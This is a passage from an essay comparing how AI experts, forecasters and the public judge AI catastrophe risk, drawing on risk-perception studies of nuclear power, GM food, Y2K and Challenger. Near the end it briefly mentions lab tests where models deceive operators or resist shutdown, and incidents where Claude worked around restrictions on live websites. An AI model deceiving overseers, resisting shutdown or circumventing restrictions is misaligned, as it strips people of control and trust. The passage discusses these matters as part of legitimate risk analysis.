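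Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need, and the longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The public's forecast was hardly worse than the experts' in this case.

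Even people who measure AI's coding ability for a living have underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that the predictions they made about software engineering on 14 January 2026 seemed much too conservative by the following month.

People who worry about AI catastrophe have a somewhat better record on this question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a contest with 421 participants, 73 per cent of whom had professional or academic experience with AI. About three-quarters gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. They expected AI to fix 88 per cent of the bugs in a well-known test by the end of 2025, and it fixed 81 per cent. On a test based on hacking competitions, they expected a score of 62 per cent, and AI scored 82 per cent.

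These worried forecasters did less well on questions about business and public opinion. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology. Those who expected AI to match people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Because most participants were worried, the contest can't show whether worried people forecast better than doubters.

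An engineer's feeling that AI is years away from doing some part of their work is weak evidence, because forecasters with a wide range of backgrounds have had the same feeling and been wrong within months. Such predictions will also get harder to check. METR's current tests can't reliably measure tasks that take a person more than 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a claim that AI can't run a month-long project may go untested for some time.

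### What each kind of knowledge is good for

The six claims in Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe require different knowledge, and nobody's work covers all of them. A person can be excellent at judging one claim and no better than a layperson at judging another. The table matches each claim with the experience that seems most relevant to it and adds probabilities that Hanne might give for this century.

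| Carlsmith's claim, in brief | Most relevant knowledge | Hanne's probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI can become good enough at planning and at work that brings power | Measured trends in AI's abilities; how models learn | 90% |
| People will have strong incentives to build and use it | How companies and governments make decisions | 90% |
| Safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | Training and testing models; computer security | 50% |
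| Some systems will seek power and do enormous damage | Running live systems and investigating their failures | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity will permanently lose power as a result | How states, armies and economies cope with a crisis | 5% |
| That loss would be an existential catastrophe | Ethics | 100% |

On the first claim, Hanne should give more weight to measured trends than to how her coding assistant behaved last week. She knows more about the second claim than many AI researchers, because she has seen managers deploy software before it was ready. Her experience with permissions and backups also helps with the fourth. On the third, she should listen to people who train models and study how they fail, including the safety researchers. They can tell her whether a model that passes its tests tends to behave the same way afterwards, which she can't learn by maintaining a booking system.

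Judging the risk of misuse also requires predicting what novices could do with AI's help, and knowing about AI or biology is apparently not enough for that. The forecasters in Epoch AI's contest gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that AI could much help people without specialist training. Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology experts and superforecasters also greatly underestimated such help.

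Hanne's six probabilities multiply to about 0.5 per cent, and the rest of her 2 per cent comes from misuse. The 5 per cent she gives to permanent loss of power lowers the result most, and she chose it because she expects somebody to switch the systems off in time. If she raised it to 20 per cent, her estimate for this route would rise from 0.5 to 2 per cent. She knows how quickly she could switch off one agent at a ferry company, but she can infer very little from that about whether a government could switch off thousands while its banks and power stations were relying on them.

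## How experts and the public have judged other technologies

Psychologists began comparing experts' views of dangerous technologies with the public's in the 1970s, when Americans were arguing about nuclear power. There is little evidence for the way people often sum up the findings, which is that experts judge risks by the facts and the public judges them by fear. In some cases, the people who knew a technology best worried about it most. If the summary were true, it would matter a great deal whether software engineers counted as experts or as members of the public.

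### Ratings of 30 hazards

For the best-known study, *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to rate the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies. Three groups were laypeople: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of the Active Club (business and professional people who do community work). The fourth group were professional risk assessors. Each participant ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed 20 times as risky scored 200.

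Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* made the rankings famous. The table shows some of them, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Item | League of Women Voters (40 people) | Students (30) | Active Club (25) | Experts (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
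| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' average ratings closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match). For the lay groups, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62.

The laypeople put nuclear power first because they were worried about a very bad year. The League members and students estimated that it killed fewer people in an average year than any other item. But almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a government report from 1975, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 early deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. However, a review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in 1978 that the report had understated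 the uncertainty in its estimates.

Slovic and his co-authors also asked the groups to rate each item on nine characteristics. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of the scale on all nine, including how involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and dreaded its risks were. Laypeople's ratings of risk rose with dread and with how likely an accident was to be fatal, while the experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

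An AI catastrophe would also be unfamiliar, involuntary, uncontrollable and deadly, so these results suggest that the public would fear it even if it were very unlikely. But they don't show that it is unlikely. It is also reasonable to care about more than the average number of deaths, because a country can absorb 10,000 separate fatal accidents in a year far more easily than one accident that kills 10,000 people in one city and leaves it uninhabitable.

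Later events partly supported both sides. The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 killed about 30 people within months, and estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands. About 350,000 people had to leave their homes. The experts were right that nuclear power would kill far fewer people than cars, but a single accident could do much more harm than all the ordinary years before it, as the League members believed. Still, nuclear power has not come close to causing 100,000 deaths in a year.

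### Whether the experts were more accurate

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judged risk differently or more accurately, though most of the studies had not checked accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, say the common belief that experts are more accurate rests on a single study with 15 experts.

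The 15 experts included a lawyer, an economist and a geographer, and none of them could have been a specialist in everything they rated, which ranged from spray cans to mountain climbing. The laypeople may also have taken "risk" to mean more than the number of deaths, in which case the correlations between their ratings and annual deaths reflect how they understood the word as well as how much they knew. The experts also rated 26 of the 30 items as riskier than any of the lay groups did, whereas experts in most later studies saw less risk than the public.

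Apart from their expertise, experts also differ from the public in age, sex, education and income, all of which affect how people rate risks. None of the nine studies matched its groups on these traits. If a survey found that software engineers feared AI less than the public did, part of the gap might exist because most software engineers are men.

In *Aviation Risk Perception* (2004), Thomson, Önkal and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and flying school. The experienced pilots had flown for 2,412 hours on average and the trainees for 55. Both groups rated 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100, and the experienced pilots' ratings matched the real frequencies better. The experienced pilots also saw less danger in some incidents, such as bird strikes, which they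 rated 30 on average and the trainees rated 46.

This is better evidence for expertise than the original study, although the trainees were about 11 years younger. But pilots who had flown more chose riskier options in imaginary emergencies. Thomson and colleagues suggest that their skill at judging the risks may have made the pilots overconfident.

Whether experience improves judgement depends largely on whether people find out when they were wrong. Weather forecasters find out within a day or so, and Wright and colleagues describe the forecasters' probabilities as excellent. Life insurance underwriters may wait 20 years to learn that they should have turned down an applicant. In one experiment, they were no better than students at directly estimating how often various events kill people, though they did better on some comparisons between events. Frequent feedback doesn't help people who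 ignore it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up.

Helicopter crashes are rare, so pilots also learn from other people's accidents. In the Turkish army, a committee investigates the causes of each accident and sends its report to every unit. Many software companies do something similar when a system fails, which is a good reason to trust an experienced engineer about why websites go down.

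### Cases where specialists were calmer

In 2015 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported that 88 per cent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought genetically modified food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. The gap was much smaller on nuclear power, with 65 per cent of the scientists and 45 per cent of the public in favour of building more nuclear power stations.

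So far, the scientists have been right that genetically modified food is safe to eat. Americans had been eating it for about 20 years when the National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that it was less safe than other food. A person who thinks the food is safe may still object to the power a few seed companies have over farmers. Pew's survey also included scientists from every field and gave an astronomer's answer as much weight as a plant geneticist's. Many were probably trusting colleagues who had studied the question, which is sensible when the specialists mostly agree.

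The millennium bug is the closest older parallel to the case of software engineers and AI. Many programs stored the year as two digits, and people feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Gutteling and Kuttschreuter (2002), in *The role of expertise in risk communication*, surveyed 91 computer experts and 253 members of the Dutch public in 1999. Neither group saw a major threat, but the public worried more. The experts felt more able to do something about the bug and were more confident that such action would work. They were also much more likely to be men (93 per cent, against 63 per cent of the public) and to be highly educated (88 per cent, against 41 per cent).

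When the year 2000 arrived, very little went wrong. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, but power stations kept running and aircraft kept flying. The experts' relative calm was justified, but partly because people like them had spent years fixing the problem. Media outlets estimated that repairs and preparation cost around $450 billion worldwide. Some countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, so the loudest warnings were probably exaggerated. But those countries often depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software suppliers had already made.

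Engineers who remember the millennium bug may see warnings about AI as another computer scare that will come to nothing. But the bug had a known cause and date, and programmers could check a repair by setting a test computer's clock forward. There is no similar test for whether people would keep control of an AI system more capable than they are.

### Cases where specialists worried more

The results were more mixed for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults and 363 leading nanotechnology scientists and engineers. The scientists were more optimistic about the benefits and less worried about five possible harms, including lost jobs, lost privacy and an arms race. But they were more worried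 than the public about pollution and new health problems.

Scheufele and colleagues think this was partly because researchers and regulators were already discussing pollution and health while newspapers rarely covered them. They don't claim the scientists were right. The following year, researchers found that some long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, so the concern about health had a real basis. However, nobody has linked nanotechnology to a health disaster on the scale of asbestos.

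Self-replicating robots were one of the five harms that worried the scientists less. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that such machines might consume the living world as they copied themselves, an idea that became known as "grey goo". This is the older example closest to the fear of runaway AI. According to NSF, the American science-funding agency, about one in ten members of the public considered tiny robots a risk, compared with about one in twenty researchers. Nobody has built such a robot, and Drexler later played down the danger. The researchers have been right so far, but they were judging machines that no one was close to building, whereas AI companies already sell AI agents and their main business is improving them.

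Engineers working on the space shuttle judged its risks better than NASA's managers did. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

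NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If management's figure had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per mission, the chance would have been 39 per cent. Like MacKenzie's committed missile users, the managers were surer of the technology than the people who worked on it.

On the evening before that flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in such cold weather. They had seen damage to the rubber seals in the rockets' joints on earlier flights, and they feared that the seals would not work properly in the cold. A senior manager told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the company approved the launch.

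The Thiokol engineers who were right about Challenger's seals had designed and tested them, so the case doesn't show, as some people may think, that engineers in general judge risk better than their bosses. The people in the AI debate most like them are those who train and test AI models, some of whom are among the most worried. An engineer who maintains a booking system is more like an aerospace engineer at another company who has never seen the seals.

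Engineers can be too confident even about their own work. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976 as its reservoir filled for the first time. A congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction. Researchers also asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges did. If the engineers' confidence had been justified and their errors independent, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 128.

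One reason for such overconfidence is that people overlook causes they haven't been shown. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed car mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start that left out some of the main ones. The mechanics should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", but despite averaging about 15 years' experience, they were almost as bad at this as laypeople. An engineer who lists the ways an AI system could escape control, and finds an answer to each, may similarly give too little weight to ways not on the list.

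### What predicts disagreement

Scientists often disagree about risk according to their field and employer. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and were more strongly opposed to imposing risks on people who had not agreed to them.

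Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see more risk than those who worked for federal organisations, private laboratories or as business consultants. In *Intuitive toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic also found differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. Employers may influence what their staff believe, but in *Risk perception and credibility of risk communication* (1992), Sjöberg suggests that people may also enter a field because they already think its risks are low.

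It is not yet clear who was right about nuclear waste. The United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from its power stations, and a store would have to isolate the waste for thousands of years. The physicists may understand the waste containers better, but the life scientists may know more about how a leak would affect people and animals.

The Swedish psychologist Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, concludes that experts see risks much as the public does except when they are responsible for managing them. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, reports that nuclear experts rated the risks of nuclear power much lower than the public did, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same. Food experts also rated some food risks much lower than the public did, but not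 those outside their responsibility.

The results on radon are inconsistent. Slovic (2012) writes in *The perception gap* that most radiation experts consider radon and medical X-rays more dangerous than the public does. Still, the findings on radon and X-rays count against the idea that knowledge simply makes people calmer, since the experts were calm about nuclear power but not about radiation in general.

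People who manage a risk may rate it low because they know the safeguards well, or because they don't want to think they are endangering anyone. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. In the Challenger case, the engineers responsible for the seals were more worried than their managers, so being responsible for a risk doesn't always lead people to rate it lower.

Researchers disagree about how much trust matters. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, argue that the American government's mishandling of waste from its weapons factories helped create deep distrust of its plans for storing other nuclear waste. Sjöberg replies that trust in those in charge usually explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in how risky people think something is. Doubt that science has all the answers seems to matter more.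 In two Swedish communities that voted against further studies for a nuclear waste store, some residents trusted the industry and the experts but still didn't want the waste.

Sjöberg makes a similar criticism of the work on dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic and his co-authors could predict the average ratings of the League members and students almost perfectly. But averages hide individual differences, and when researchers look at individuals, the same kind of model explains only about 20 per cent of the variation. This work therefore doesn't justify concluding that a particular person fears AI because it is new and frightening.

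People can also judge a technology differently depending on whether they benefit from it or bear its risks. Farmers who grow genetically modified crops and the companies that sell the seeds get most of the direct benefit, while shoppers who see no difference in price or taste have little reason to accept even a tiny risk. Similarly, a town that stores nuclear waste takes on a risk so that people elsewhere can have electricity.

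### Experts and the public on AI

In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, mostly people who had presented work at AI conferences, and 5,410 American adults. It published a comparison of the two groups in April 2025.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
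| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The 39-point gap on the effect of AI is narrower than the 51-point gap over modified food but wider than the 20-point gap over nuclear power stations. The UCL survey also found that AI researchers were more positive than the British public. One possible reason for the gap, suggested by the row about personal benefit, is that most of the experts expected to gain from AI and most of the public did not.

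The experts also disagreed among themselves, in ways similar to those in the nuclear waste survey. Sixty per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39 per cent of those who worked for private companies. Sixty-three per cent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of the women. The experts were mostly men, which could explain some of the gap between them and the public.

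These results concern AI in general, and the survey cited by the UCL team showed that many AI scientists expect great risks as well as great benefits. "For or against" is therefore a poor summary of views on AI, though it was a fair one for nuclear engineers, because those who favoured nuclear power usually thought it safe as well.

Polls that ask the public directly about extinction have found a lot of concern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. In October 2025, a YouGov poll found that 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. If "likely" means a probability above a half, most Americans were far more pessimistic than the median AI researcher in 2023, who put the probability at 5 per cent.

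But the public's answers, like researchers', depend on the question. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several causes was most likely to make humanity extinct. Forty-two per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI. People who say AI is likely to destroy humanity may not have thought about it before the poll and may never think about it again. Many of them have presumably not changed their long-term plans, such as saving for a pension.

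### Why AI doesn't fit the older pattern

In the debates over nuclear power and genetically modified food, most of the leading specialists said the technology was safe enough, and a few disagreed. Three engineers, for example, resigned from General Electric's nuclear business in 1976 because they thought its reactors were dangerous. In AI, two of the scientists who did most to create the technology warn of extinction, as do the heads of companies that sell it. An engineer who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can't simply claim to side with the experts against a frightened public, because the experts are divided.

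Specialists have warned about dangers in their own field before. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, then relaxed them over the next few years as experiments went ahead without the feared harm. People who doubt AI risk can take some encouragement from this, but the biologists had paused the riskiest work first and could test the danger on weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories.

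Sjöberg's finding about responsibility suggests that people at frontier companies would rate the danger from AI lower than everyone else does. Some staff do, but the companies' best-known leaders have publicly said the opposite. People who think the warnings are advertising can say the executives don't believe them, while people who accept the warnings can say the danger must be unusually clear if even those responsible admit it. The older studies can't show which explanation is right, because the companies in them rarely publicized the dangers of their products.

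Distrust of companies also affects fear of AI differently from fear of nuclear power. When a nuclear company said its power station was safe, people who distrusted the company became more afraid. When an AI company says its product might end the world, people who distrust it may become less afraid because they think it is exaggerating, or more afraid because they believe the warning and don't trust the company to handle the danger. Pew found that most experts and most of the public lacked confidence in AI companies, but that result alone doesn't show how worried they were about extinction.

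Software engineers don't clearly belong to either the expert or the public group in the older studies. They know much more than the public about how programs fail, but most have never trained a large model or studied how one might escape control. In some ways they are like the astronomer whom Pew asked about genetically modified food, except that the astronomer could rely on broad agreement among specialists, while engineers have to decide which AI specialists to believe.

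Engineers who build products with AI agents are more like the Dutch computer experts in 1999, because they are responsible for part of the risk and feel able to manage it. Hanne, the ferry company's engineer, is confident because she can switch her agent off. The Dutch experts' confidence turned out to be justified, but they were dealing with a fault that programmers understood completely.

### Judging a risk without an accident record

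The 1979 study could compare people's ratings with estimated annual deaths for 25 of its 30 items. Some of those estimates were reliable counts of deaths, but the one for nuclear power depended on uncertain calculations about accidents that had not happened. An estimate for human extinction caused by AI would depend entirely on such calculations.

Suppose Hanne rated AI by expected deaths per year, as the 15 experts seem to have rated their hazards. Her 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 160 million expected deaths, comes to about 2.2 million a year until 2100. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so she would have to rank AI above motor vehicles, which the experts put first. She could also use numbers and ignore dread by counting only deaths that had already happened, but then AI would be near the bottom of the list.

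Wright and colleagues argue that expert judgement is suspect when an event is very rare, because the experts have had no chance to learn from their mistakes. Their example is BSE, or "mad cow disease", in Britain. In the early 1990s politicians selectively used experts' predictions to reassure people that beef was safe, and the experts had judged the number of human deaths poorly. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain, far more than the reassurances implied but far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that some scientists later feared. Because the experts erred in both directions, the case doesn't show whether to raise or lower an expert's estimate of extinction.

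People can still learn from smaller events if they are similar enough to the one they fear. Toxicologists have to make this kind of inference when they test chemicals on animals, and Kraus and colleagues found them sharply divided over how well the results predict effects on people. AI researchers disagree similarly about laboratory tests in which models deceive their operators or resist being switched off. Sceptics may think the tests too artificial to reveal much, while worried researchers may see an early sign of what more capable models would do outside the laboratory.

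AI companies have also begun to publish accounts of real incidents, including some in which Claude worked around restrictions on live websites. If they investigated and shared every such case, as the Turkish army does with helicopter accidents, engineers and safety researchers could learn how often restrictions fail and how long people take to notice. They would learn much less about whether people could regain control from a system that resisted, because the companies could still shut the system down in the incidents published so far.
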